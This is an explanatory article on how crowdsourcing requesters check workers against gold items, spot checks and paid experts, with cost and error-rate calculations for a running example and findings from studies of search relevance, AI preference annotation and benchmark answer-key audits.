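# Checking Crowd Workers Against Known Answers and Paid Experts When Ground Truth Is Scarce

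## What a requester cannot see, and what a trusted answer reveals

In crowdsourced labelling, a person or company, called the requester, splits a large job that needs human judgment into small questions, called items, and pays many people over the internet to answer them. A retailer may want to know whether a search result fits what the shopper typed, or a travel site may want to know whether two records describe the same hotel. Marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk connect requesters with workers they will never meet. The answers are used to train or test software, or to clean up a database.

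Requesters usually pay by the answer, and often very little. In *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data*, an early study of one crowdsourcing marketplace, Su, Pavlov and colleagues paid one cent an answer in late 2006, and workers earned an average of $0.78 to $3.06 an hour, depending on the task. Workers paid this way can earn more by answering faster, and the fastest way to answer is without reading the item. Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff, in *Managing the Quality of Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, observed that a substantial number of workers appeared to do this to raise their hourly wage.

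Speed alone does not prove that a worker is careless, though. When Su and colleagues had workers sort products by age group, the two best-paid workers in one run earned $6.53 and $5.52 an hour and got 97% and 96% of their answers right. In a run that involved matching hotel records, the best-paid worker earned $2.67 an hour and got 44% right, though on only about 15 items. Both kinds of worker look the same to the requester, because both return their answers quickly.

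### A job of 2,000 items

In the running example from here on, a requester has 2,000 yes/no items and wants five answers to each, 10,000 in all, from 100 workers who give 100 answers apiece. A worker who reads an item carefully is right 90% of the time, and this care costs the worker $0.05 an answer in time and attention. A worker who guesses is right 50% of the time and bears no cost. The accuracy gap, Δ, is the difference of 40 percentage points. An expert will answer any item for $2, and the requester treats the expert's answer as correct.

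The requester takes the majority answer on each item. With five careful workers, the majority is wrong only if at least three of them err, which happens with probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 17 wrong labels in 2,000. Five guessers produce about 1,000, no better than a coin. The cases in between deteriorate faster than one might expect:

| Guessers among the five workers on each item | Chance that the majority is wrong | Wrong labels in 2,000 |
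|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 17 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 56 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 164 |
| 3 | 20% | 400 |
| 4 | 35% | 700 |
| 5 | 50% | 1,000 |

One guesser in each group of five more than triples the errors, yet that guesser gains only $5 over the whole job, which is what 100 careful answers would have cost them.

Sending all 2,000 items to the expert would cost $4,000, eight times the $500 worth of effort the whole crowd would need to do the work carefully. It would also make the crowd unnecessary, because the requester would have a trusted answer to every item. Checking is useful only when trusted answers are too scarce or too expensive to cover the whole job, so the requester has to infer a lot from a few of them.

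### Effort, skill and unclear items

Comparing a worker's answer with a trusted one shows whether the worker was right, but the requester wants to know whether the worker tried. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe this problem using contract theory. The annotator chooses a level of commitment that the company cannot observe, so the company has to base payment on an imperfect sign of it. In one version of their model, the annotator considers a question properly with probability θ and otherwise picks an answer at random.

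Carried over to yes/no items with a right answer, and with *s* for the chance that the worker is right when trying, that gives an accuracy of

*a* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)/2.

Here θ is effort and *s* is skill, and the requester can measure only *a*. Suppose a worker in the running example is 70% accurate. They might have normal skill (*s* = 0.9) but read only half the items and guess the rest, or they might read every item (θ = 1) but find the work hard (*s* = 0.7). Better incentives could change the first worker's behaviour but would not help the second, who needs training or a different task.

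Some items also lead conscientious workers into error. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010), Le, Edmonds and colleagues had workers judge product searches for a large online retailer. Under the instructions, an iPhone case returned for the query "iphone" counted as "Not Matching", since the shopper most likely wants the phone. A conscientious person who skimmed the instructions could easily answer "Matching" for every phone case in the batch. Le and colleagues distinguish such workers, whom they call ethical but mistaken, from those who answer as many questions as quickly as possible for the money. Ethical but mistaken workers leave some errors in the data, whereas none of the other group's data is usable.

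Tasks also differ in difficulty. In the Su study, workers who had passed no screening test got 94% of the age-group answers right and 68% of the brand names, at the same price and on the same marketplace. The brand question may have been harder, but it also required typing, while the age question offered three options to click. Part of the difference may therefore come from effort, and the accuracy figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

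Requesters have tried to measure effort more directly with attention checks, items that tell the worker which answer to select, so that anyone who reads them passes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, used such checks and still had to drop an annotator who passed them. This person's agreement with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotator was evidently reading, but the checks could not show whether the low agreement came from poor judgment or a different idea of "negative".

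A requester can also put the same question to the same worker twice. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), repeating 5% of a 10,000-answer job adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and exposes people who answer at random. It does not identify the items on which nobody holds a stable view, and it would miss a worker who presses "yes" every time, since that worker's answers are consistent.

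### Ground truth and how requesters consult it

The ground truth of an item is its correct answer or, more realistically, the best available stand-in for it. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues tested their method of transcribing old newspapers against 24,080 words transcribed by two professionals. The method made 216 errors, but the professional transcripts turned out to contain 189 of their own. A requester who docked a worker for every mismatch with their transcripts would often have been wrong.

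Requesters compare workers' answers with ground truth in two main ways. A gold item is one for which the requester has a trusted answer before any worker sees it, and it is placed unmarked among the ordinary items. In a spot check, the requester obtains a trusted answer to an ordinary item after workers have answered it, then compares the answers. The check rate, *p*, is the probability that any given answer is checked in either of these ways.

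*MultiWorldBench* (2026) spot-checks the work of annotators who judge video. Inspectors review a random 20% of each completed batch, and if more than 10% of the inspected answers are wrong, a different annotator redoes the entire batch.

An oracle is any source of trusted answers that the requester can consult, usually for a price. In *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, Dong, Li and Wang (2021) count both a partly labelled dataset and an expert on call as oracles, and their α-cost oracle is one whose price is included in the model. They also observe that ground truth is not readily available in most settings.

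One trusted answer reveals little about a worker. In the running example, a guesser passes a single check half the time and a careful worker fails one check in ten. Several checks together give an estimate of *a*, and well-chosen items can help separate effort from skill. If an item is so easy that anyone who reads it gets it right, *s* is close to 1 and accuracy depends only on effort. Suppose a worker scores 70% on ordinary gold items. If the same worker scores 100% on very easy ones, the shortfall on ordinary items comes from limited skill. If the worker scores 75% on the easy ones, θ is 0.5, and the 70% is what a capable person who guesses half the time would get.

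The inference assumes that workers try equally hard on both sorts of item, but very easy items tend to stand out. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested a version of this concern with 90 paid annotators recruited through Prolific. Some checks were explicit instructions to pick a certain option, and others were ordinary questions whose answers were nearly certain. The ordinary questions were better at telling good annotators from bad, with a larger gap in accuracy on the remaining work between people who passed every check and people who failed at least one.

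### Comparing workers with one another

Trusted answers are scarce, but each item in the running example already has five workers' answers, so a requester could try to judge workers by how often they agree. Two careful workers give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while two guessers do so 50% of the time.

Checking workers' answers against each other is an older idea than most of the literature on gold items. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) described the ESP Game, which showed the same picture to two strangers and gave them points when they typed the same word. In four months, 13,630 players produced almost 1.3 million labels, and the game needed no known correct answers. Su and colleagues likewise paid for an answer only if most of the workers on that item agreed with it. Statisticians have also built truth inference models, which estimate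 the workers' accuracy and the true answers together from the crowd's answers. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward workers according to how their answers relate to other people's.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler note in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* that scores based only on agreement among workers can be almost as good as scores computed with every true answer. But this assumes that most workers are right, which their answers alone cannot confirm. On yes/no questions, two workers who make independent errors agree 82% of the time whether each is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Agreement alone therefore cannot distinguish a crowd that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong.

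Liu, Steyvers and Ihler make a similar point about estimates of quantities. If all workers overestimate prices by the same amount, comparing their estimates won't reveal the bias, so the requester needs some items with known answers.

The iPhone cases make it plausible that a crowd could be only 10% accurate. If most workers take a phone case to be a match, agreement will be high and the majority label on those items will be wrong. One gold item of that sort would expose the misreading. Le and colleagues list other things besides correctness that can produce agreement, including a shared cultural bias, an ambiguous question, and collusion, where workers coordinate their answers. Von Ahn and Dabbish had already worried that players might all decide to type "a" for every picture.

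### From search results to AI training

Gold items became a standard part of commercial crowdsourcing around 2010. reCAPTCHA had already used the principle on a huge scale. It showed web users two distorted words, only one of which had a known reading, and accepted a reading of the other only from people who got the known one right. In the Le study, run on the CrowdFlower platform, workers first had to get through 20 training items with known answers, then saw five gold items for every 20 ordinary ones. Workers who missed a gold item received an explanation, and the platform warned and then blocked those whose accuracy stayed low. Of the 149 people who did the training, 116 passed.

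The experiment also showed that accuracy alone can overrate a worker who makes no effort. About 83% of the search results under test were "Not Matching", so a worker could be 83% accurate by giving that answer every time. Le and colleagues varied the mix of answers among the gold items. The majority label was most accurate, at 87.7%, when the gold answers were spread most evenly, compared with 85% when they followed the real proportions. Le and colleagues suggest that workers learn which answer is common and favor it. This is plausible, though the difference is modest and comes from a single task.

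The largest new use of crowd workers is in training AI models. Companies show annotators two or more responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model towards the preferred ones. Some annotators still rush. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected such preferences in five countries, made 9.4% of its training-phase tasks into tests with one sensible answer. In one, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and three of the four responses were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Over the whole project, the organisers removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality or performance checks.

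Tests like these measure whether someone is reading. They are much less useful for checking judgments on ordinary comparisons, where two decent responses differ in tone or length and reasonable people disagree. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that ground-truth labels often do not exist for this sort of data. A partial solution is to accept a range of ratings. *Play Favorites* (2025) collected three expert ratings for each item in a subset of its data and counted a crowd rating as accurate if it fell between the lowest and the highest.

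It is hard to tell from published papers how many projects check their annotators' work at all. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers use human judges to evaluate long machine-written texts, found that 6% of papers mention filtering out poor data and 22% mention some procedure to ensure quality. Some of the other projects may have checked without reporting it, or left the checking to the firm that supplied the annotators.

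## Getting trusted answers and working out what they cost

Most of the cost of a trusted answer is the time one competent person spends reading one item. The requester gets more comparisons for the same money if that person answers the item before the job starts. In the running example, the requester can then show the item to all 100 workers, so the expert's $2 answer costs two cents a comparison. If the expert instead answers an ordinary item after the crowd has finished, the requester can compare the answer only with the five that workers gave, at 40 cents a comparison.

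Collecting trusted answers in advance adds a cost, because the requester then pays workers to answer "gold" items, whose answers are already known. If the requester pays only for right answers, and care costs the worker $0.05 per answer and raises the chance of a right answer by 0.4, the payment must be at least $0.125 to make care worthwhile. At that rate, a careful worker, who is right 90% of the time, earns an average of $0.1125 per answer. The crowd earns $1,125 for its 10,000 ordinary answers, and every 1,000 answers to gold items add $112.50.

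### Answers from old data and from an expert's desk

The cheapest trusted answers are those somebody else has already paid for. Dong and colleagues ran their experiments on datasets of this kind, including one of 500 movie reviews that workers sorted into positive and negative, with the right answers taken from the review website. But existing labels reflect the instructions they were made under, which may differ from those of the new job. If an earlier retailer counted a phone case as a match for "iphone", checking against its labels would penalize every worker who followed the stricter instructions in the Le study.

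A requester with no such data can have an expert answer some of the job's own items in advance. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) paid workers to judge the references that back up entries in an online database. Its gold items were drawn at random from the 2,310 references in the job and labelled by hand. The number of gold items was based on an estimate of the most tasks any one worker would take on. This is sensible, because a worker who runs out of new gold items starts to see repeats. In the running example, 50 gold items cost $100. If each batch contains ten of them among 100 ordinary items, a worker could complete five batches before seeing a gold item twice.

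Drawing the gold items at random makes them resemble the real work, including its awkward cases. An expert who picks items by hand tends to choose clear ones, which are easier to defend when a worker complains but less representative of the work.

### Altering items so that the answer follows

Requesters can also start from a known answer and build the item around it. For example, they can take a search result that certainly matches, such as an iPhone returned for the query "iphone", and replace the phone with a phone case. Under the retailer's instructions the right answer is then "Not Matching", and nobody has to judge the new pair. Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues automated this in *Programmatic Gold* (2011). Their software produced gold items containing the kinds of mistake that workers tended to miss, and the platform used them to catch careless workers and teach the others. They reported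 that the process reduced the manual labour of running a crowd and improved the results.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts who were checking claims in research reports written by AI systems. They took real sentences from the reports and introduced the kinds of errors such systems make, such as reversing cause and effect, citing the wrong source, or stretching a finding beyond its original field. They verified each altered sentence by hand, but they only had to confirm that the change had introduced an error, whereas deciding whether an arbitrary sentence in a technical report is true can take hours.

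The requester pays once to work out the alterations and very little for each item after that. If the expert in the running example takes one minute to confirm an alteration and four minutes on a new item, $100 buys 200 altered items instead of 50 new ones. The larger supply also means fewer repeats.

The method is biased toward wrong items because breaking things is easier than making them right. To get true claims, Huang and colleagues needed a separate procedure. They chose narrow claims with an explicit citation, had a language model check that the cited source supported them, and then had a person confirm it. They ended up with four false claims for every true one. If any label short of "supported" counted as catching an error, an expert who rejected everything would have scored 80%. In the search test by Le and colleagues, "Not Matching" was likewise the safe answer. Altered items also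 test only for errors that the requester thought of, so a worker can become very good at spotting swapped phone cases and still misjudge a refurbished phone.

### Letting a model choose the gold

Some AI models are trained on comparisons in which an annotator picks the better of two responses. Often these comparisons have no right answer to look up, and there is no obvious way to create one by adding an error to a response. Liu and colleagues propose choosing gold from the unlabelled data with the help of a reward model, which is trained to predict which response people will prefer.

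Their model of how annotators respond to a bonus for passing a test leads to two requirements for gold items. The answer should be certain, because an item on which attentive people split evenly cannot distinguish attentive annotators from those who guess. The item should also look like the others and come from the same distribution, so that annotators treat it the same way.

The reward model gives each response a score, *r*₁ for the first and *r*₂ for the second, and the estimated chance that people prefer the first is

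*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

The certainty of the item is then *c* = 2 × |*p* − ½|. If the two responses have equal scores, *c* is 0. If the first scores two points more than the second, *p* is about 0.88 and *c* is about 0.76. A five-point lead gives a *c* of about 0.99. The requester computes *c* for every item and keeps the items with the highest values. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred.

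They tested whether a reward model's most confident picks have the right answer. On most of six sets of preferences, one model agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of the items in its most confident tenth, and two other models showed the same trend. The test slightly favored the method, because the labels in one set came from GPT-4 and not from people, and in another set they dropped the pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe. Agreement just above 90% could still leave four or five doubtful items in a gold set of 50, which is presumably why they suggest that human experts look over the candidates. In the running example, an expert charges $100 to read 50 candidates, the same as to write 50 gold items from scratch, so the model saves money only by keeping the expert from wasting time on items too unclear to use.

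In their experiment on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, the ordinary gold questions that worked better than explicit instructions were chosen this way. Each of the 90 annotators saw nine pairs of responses and chose the safer response in each. Two pairs were gold, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the gold pairs were ordinary ones on which the reward model was more than 99.99% confident. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select.

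| Type of gold item | Accuracy on the other seven items, for those who passed | For those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs chosen by the model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pairs with an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence. Each annotator answered seven other items, so a gap of 11.1 points is less than one item per person. The relevant figure is the difference between the two gaps, which is 4.1 points. With 45 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is at least five points, even if equal numbers passed and failed.

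The instructed checks may also have failed annotators who were doing their job. Liu and colleagues picked the required response at random, so the instruction was sometimes to choose the more harmful one. An annotator who weighed the two responses properly but overlooked the added sentence would have failed those checks.

### Whether confident gold is too easy

Very easy items clearly separate workers who read them from workers who guess. In the running example, a guesser gets ten out of ten right about once in a thousand attempts, while a careful worker almost always does. But many careless workers glance at each item and go with their first impression instead of guessing.

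Suppose a glance costs the worker one cent, gets the near-certain items right 98% of the time, and gets ordinary items right 65% of the time. This worker has an 82% chance of a perfect score on ten near-certain gold items. The requester would probably rate the worker as excellent while receiving answers closer to guesswork than to the 90% accuracy that careful work produces. Ten gold items drawn at random from the job would reveal the lower accuracy, since the worker would miss three or four of them on average.

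The two requirements that Liu and colleagues set out therefore conflict, because gold made up of only the most certain items no longer resembles the rest of the work. Their experiment could not show how much this matters, because they had also filtered the seven other items, keeping only those on which a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 0.9. It showed that annotators who did well on very clear items also did well on fairly clear ones, but not how they would do on harder comparisons, such as two decent responses that differ in tone. A requester who uses a model to find gold would do well to add some harder items that experts have answered and agreed on, and to look at the scores on the two kinds of gold separately.

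### Having an expert look afterwards

Spot checks avoid the problem of resemblance because the checked items are the work itself. Buyanov, Yaskova and colleagues (2025) describe a thorough version in *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset*. Their annotators sorted Russian social media posts by signs of suicide risk, in blocks of 2,000. The person who wrote the instructions independently labelled 185 posts from each block while the annotators were working, to avoid waiting for them to finish. If more than 15% of the labels differed, a reviewer read the mismatches one by one, and if too many still looked wrong, the block went back to the annotator. The highest mismatch rate was 14.55% in the training data and 13.99% in the test data, so every block passed.

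The running example also has 2,000 items, so checking at the same rate would cost $370 and cover 925 answers, about nine per worker. Checking only 100 items would cost $200 and cover 500 answers. If the requester picks them at random, each worker would have five checked answers on average, but about 11 of the 100 workers would have two or fewer. Gold items avoid this unevenness because the requester decides how many each worker sees.

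Some projects use the expert only for items on which the crowd is closely split. In *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (2026), a study of metaphor, four Prolific workers labelled each example, and an adjudicator decided those with no majority after seeing the four labels. In the running example, five careful workers split three to two on about 8% of items, or 162 of the 2,000. Sending these to the expert costs $324 and corrects about 16 of the 17 labels that a careful crowd would get wrong.

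Those 162 answers are a badly misleading test of the workers, however. The requester picked the items on which two or three people were wrong, and a careful worker is right on only 58% of them. A requester who judged workers by this score would conclude that even careful workers weren't trying. To judge workers fairly, the requester has to choose some of the checked items at random.

### What experts charge

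The $2 in the running example stands for a wide range of real prices. Job listings advertise one part of the price, the hourly rate. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median rate advertised to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another over the four weeks to December 4, 2026. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported listings at $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

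Academic projects pay far less, partly because of where they recruit. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, doctoral students earned $15 an hour, workers on Prolific earned $10, and the undergraduates who checked the subject matter earned $5. The undergraduates knew more physics than the average crowd worker but cost less because of where they lived.

A requester needs the price per item, which also depends on how long an item takes. Three projects published enough to work it out:

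| Project | Who did the judging | Pay per hour | Price per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MRMR* (2025), a test of search across academic subjects | Annotators working in their own academic major | $7 | $0.47 to validate a question, $1.17 to annotate one |
| *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in Chinese | Two reviewers with master's degrees in law | $15 | $0.56 to review a consultation |
| *KoBLEX* (2025), a test of legal question answering in Korean | Legal experts | About $30 | $0.94 to revise or evaluate an answer |

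All three cost less than $2. That pays for four minutes of work at $30 an hour, but only 18 seconds at $400 an hour. A requester who needed a civil rights attorney for four minutes an item would pay about $27 for each trusted answer, and 50 gold items would cost more than the entire crowd. Trusted answers can also be expensive at lower rates if the items take a long time. Huang and colleagues paid their experts about $30 an hour, but the job took more than 400 expert-hours because a single difficult claim could take hours to resolve.

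With the expert at $2, the costs in the running example break down as follows. The row for altered items keeps the assumption that confirming one takes a quarter of the usual time.

| Source of trusted answers | Paid once | Paid for each comparison with a worker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing labels | Nothing | $0.11 to the worker |
| 50 items answered in advance | $100 | $0.11 to the worker |
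| 200 altered items | $100, plus the work of devising the alterations | $0.11 to the worker |
| 50 items chosen by a model and read by the expert | $100, plus computing | $0.11 to the worker |
| Spot checks | Nothing | $0.40 to the expert |

Gold items answered in advance become cheaper than spot checks at about 350 comparisons. With ten gold items for each worker, 1,000 comparisons cost $212.50 with gold and $400 with spot checks. A second job with the same gold would cost $112.50, as long as workers have not learned to recognise the items.

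### The α-cost oracle as a price

Dong and colleagues represent all of this with a single number, α. In their model, a platform pays its workers a total of *P* for a batch of work. If it also consults the oracle, it pays *P*(1 + α) and receives a signal, such as the workers' true accuracy, that reveals how much effort they made. The check therefore costs α*P*. When the oracle is an expert rather than a partly labelled dataset, they describe the expert as "α more expensive than a normal worker".

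For an expert who checks the crowd's work, α follows from quantities that a requester can look up. If the expert charges *c* an item, each item has *n* answers at an average pay of *w*, and the expert reads a share *f* of the items, then

α = *f* × *c* / (*n* × *w*).

Checking every item in the running example gives α = 2 / (5 × 0.1125) ≈ 3.6, or $4,000 on top of $1,125 in pay. Dong and colleagues tested values from 0.05 to 0.40 by simulating 800 rounds of a crowd judging whether pictures showed a blue bird. The platform's results worsened only moderately as the oracle became more expensive. The researchers conclude that the approach suits a wide range of settings, and elsewhere in the paper that it works even when the oracle costs a great deal. The experiment did not test such high costs, since its most expensive oracle cost about a ninth as much, relative to pay, as a full expert check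 in the running example.

The tested range of α fits partial checking quite well. In the running example, it means spot-checking between 28 and 225 of the 2,000 items. Checking at Buyanov and colleagues' rate covers 185 items and gives an α of 0.33. The 50 gold items, with ten shown to each worker, give an α of 0.19 on the first job and 0.10 on later ones.

But a partial check gives less information than the model assumes. The oracle in the definition reveals true effort, whereas 185 spot checks give about nine noisy comparisons per worker. The range of prices fits checking a sample, while the assumed information is what a full inspection would give. Any result that depends on both will overstate how cost-effective checking is.

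Another problem with tying the price to *P* is that doubling the workers' pay would double the modeled price of the check, although the expert still charges $2. The learning system that Dong and colleagues build on this oracle calls the oracle after deciding to pay much of the crowd the minimum, which is when α*P* is lowest.

Published pay fits better with reading α as an expert's premium over a worker. Doctoral students in the *SafeTutors* project earned 1.5 times as much per hour as the Prolific workers, which gives an α of 0.5. The gap per answer is much larger in the running example, where an expert's answer costs $2 and a worker's about 11 cents, nearly 18 times less. Some of that difference must come from how long each of them spends on an item.

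The α calculated from the formula above summarizes one particular checking plan. It is a poor guide to what a different plan would cost, and it doesn't account for gold that the requester pays for once and reuses.

### When the expert is wrong

So far the expert's answer has counted as correct. Huang and colleagues tested that assumption directly by hiding claims with known answers among the items the experts checked, so that they made up a quarter of the total. The experts were doctoral students, each with at least one first-author paper in the area they were checking. Each had proposed the research questions and picked the three reports they felt most confident judging, and their full pay depended on passing the hidden test. Working alone, they got 60.8% of the hidden claims right.

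This figure shows that a qualified, motivated person with limited time can be a poor source of trusted answers on hard items. It is not a typical error rate for experts, because most of the hidden claims contained errors designed to look like plausible mistakes, and the experts were reading long reports, in which attention fades.

The same experts did much better as reviewers. Over three more rounds, they saw the verdicts and evidence of successively stronger AI checkers and decided whether to change their own labels. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%, although they had no way of knowing how good each checker was. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims again, because no comparison group spent the extra time without the AI checkers.

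Hiring a second expert may help less than it seems. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the answers more accurate. Faculty members were often worse than doctoral students on fine details of the recent literature.

The effect on checking is easy to work out for yes/no items. Let *a* be the worker's accuracy and *e* the expert's. If their errors are independent, the worker's answer matches the expert's with probability

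*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*).

A guesser matches the expert 50% of the time, however accurate the expert is. A careful worker who would match a perfect expert 90% of the time matches a 90.9% accurate expert 83% of the time and a 60.8% accurate expert 59% of the time. In general, an expert with accuracy *e* shrinks the accuracy gap Δ to Δ(2*e* − 1). In the running example, the gap falls from 40 points to about 33 with the better expert and to under 9 with the worse one, where the requester would still pay $2 an answer but could barely tell careful work from guessing.

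Errors in gold items do more concentrated damage, because the same error affects every worker who sees the item. If workers were also shown explanations like those in the Le study, those who had answered correctly would be taught the mistake.

Published answer keys contain many such errors. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions used to test AI systems. They kept 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of wrong answers is smaller than these counts suggest, since many revisions fixed only the formatting or the worked explanation. But among the items that failed the first inspection, only about half of the answers were fully valid. Correcting the faulty questions and answers raised AI models' measured accuracy on those items by 30 to 40 percentage points. Some of that rise may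 be circular, because the auditors used AI models' answers as one of their signals. Most of it probably came from correct answers that had been marked wrong because of errors in the key, as happens to careful workers checked against bad gold answers.

A requester can look for wrong gold answers by checking where capable answerers disagree with them. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) did this for eight sets of cybersecurity questions in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. They flagged 1,140 items on which most AI models disagreed with the official answer, and had an automated checker with web search examine 998 of them. The official answer was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653, with the rest unresolved. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but not enough to change it. At $2 an item, having an expert read all 998 would cost about $8 per wrong label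 found.

The same approach works with a crowd. In the running example, 20 workers answer each gold item. If 15 of them contradict it, either the gold is wrong or many workers have misread the instructions in the same way, as with the phone cases. Independent mistakes by careful workers would almost never produce that result. Having the expert reread the item costs $2 and is worthwhile whichever explanation is right.

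On some tasks, two people may label the same item differently without either being wrong. Buyanov and colleagues had two machine-learning specialists on their team label 200 posts for signs of suicide risk. The specialists' agreement was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect, the same as for three colleagues who had not seen the instructions before. The author of the instructions agreed with those three colleagues on 95%, 75% and 55% of a sample of posts, and the colleagues could justify their choice in many of the disputed cases. One post said the writer's hands were shaking like a drunkard's, which could describe a drinking problem, fear or an illness.

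The team trained its hired annotators on 100 posts that already had labels, and 54.2% of their answers matched those labels. A specialist then read the remaining answers and accepted the defensible ones, which raised the share counted as correct to 73.5%. Scoring against the existing labels alone would have marked nearly a fifth of all the answers wrong even though the specialist found them defensible.

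Buyanov and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing labels at a coarser level. Their scheme had dozens of categories, but the 185-post check covered only whether a post pointed towards suicide risk, away from it, or neither. Another option is to use only items on which everyone agrees. In their trial, the person who wrote the instructions accepted every label in a sample of posts on which all three colleagues had agreed, but they had agreed on only 33% of the posts. Gold chosen that way would be reliable but would leave two-thirds of the job unchecked, including all the posts that are difficult to judge.

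## How many checks it takes to judge a worker

A requester with trusted answers still has to decide how many of each worker's answers to check against them and what score to accept. Luck affects every score, so some careful workers will fail and some guessers will pass. Before the job starts, the requester can work out how often this will happen.

If the requester checks *n* answers and sets a pass mark of *t*, a worker with accuracy *a* passes with probability

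Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *a*^*i* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *i*), summed over *i* from *t* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* answers out of *n*. With five checks and a pass mark of four, a careful worker in the running example passes with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.92. A guesser passes in 6 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, or 19% of the time. The table also includes the 70% accurate worker who reads half the items and guesses the rest.

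| Checks per worker | Pass mark | Careful workers who pass | Guessers who pass | Half-guessers who pass | Expert cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 19% | 53% | $200 |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 5% | 38% | $400 |
| 20 | 15 | 99% | 2% | 42% | $800 |

The costs are for spot checks, assuming that each expert answer is used in five comparisons and that the requester assigns items so that every worker has the same number checked.

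Twenty checks with a pass mark of 15 separate careful workers from guessers almost perfectly, but they let through more half-guessers than ten checks do, because 75% is barely above a half-guesser's average score. Raising the mark to 17 cuts the share of half-guessers who pass to 11%, but it also cuts the share of careful workers who pass to 87%. With ten checks, 99% of careful workers and 17% of guessers pass at a mark of seven, compared with 74% and 1% at a mark of nine. The best mark depends on whether passing a poor worker or rejecting a careful one is worse for the requester.

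The number of checks needed also depends on how many workers guess. Suppose only five of the 100 workers do. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, about five guessers and seven careful workers fail, so most of the workers who fail are careful. With 20 checks and a pass mark of 15, the five guessers fail along with about one careful worker. A requester who expects few guessers should give workers who fail more checks before dismissing them.

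### Stopping early

Many workers don't need all ten checks. In the running example, each right answer multiplies the odds that a worker is careful by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The requester can start from even odds and stop when the odds reach about 19 to 1 that the worker is careful or 14 to 1 that the worker is guessing. A worker then passes after getting the first five right, or fails after getting two of the first three wrong. Careful workers need about 7.5 checks on average and guessers about 5.5, and the error rates are no higher than when everyone gets ten checks.

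*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) develops a test of this kind for a related problem, deciding when to stop buying answers to an item. The paper notes that the method could extend to exams that sort people into "mastery" and "non-mastery". Such a test suits gold items, which a platform can show one at a time. It saves less on spot checks, where each expert answer is used to check five workers, some of whom may already have passed.

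### A smaller accuracy gap

The number of checks rises steeply as careful and careless work become harder to tell apart. To keep the error rates at about 7% for careful workers and 5% for guessers, the requester needs roughly

*n* ≈ ((1.48 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)) + 1.64 × ½) / Δ)²

checks, where *a* is the accuracy of careful work, Δ is its lead over guessing, and 1.48 and 1.64 come from the normal distribution. With *a* = 0.9 and Δ = 0.4, this gives 10. If the items are harder and careful workers get only 70% right, it gives 56, and spot checks on that scale would cost $2,240. At 60% it gives about 240, more than twice the number of answers that any worker in the example provides.

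Halving Δ alone would quadruple *n*. Here the increase is larger, because scores also vary more for a worker who is right 70% of the time than for one who is right 90% of the time.

An unreliable expert increases the number of checks needed, just as a harder task does. The requester would need about 18 checks instead of 10 with an expert who is right 90.9% of the time, like the reviewers in Huang and colleagues' last round, and about 320 with one who is right 60.8% of the time.

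Some workers fall between the two groups. Ipeirotis (2011), a crowdsourcing researcher, objected in a workshop talk that a fixed threshold drops decent workers whose answers are still useful and gives good workers no reason to do better than the threshold. He suggested asking how many workers of a given quality it takes to reach the requester's standard. In the running example, it takes nine workers who are each 70% accurate to match one careful worker, with a majority answer that is right 90% of the time.

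### When most of the answers are the same

The calculations so far assume equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. If 90% of the items are "yes", a worker who always presses "yes" scores 90% on gold items drawn at random. A careful worker also scores 90%, so no number of checks will tell the two apart.

Real jobs are often this lopsided. In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues used a set of product pairs in which only 12% were the same product, so someone who always answered "different" would be right 88% of the time. In the search test by Le and colleagues, always answering "Not Matching" would have scored 83%, while workers averaged between 69% and 79% in the five versions of the experiment. A pass mark of 80% on items like these would have passed someone who gave the same answer every time without reading the items, and failed the average worker.

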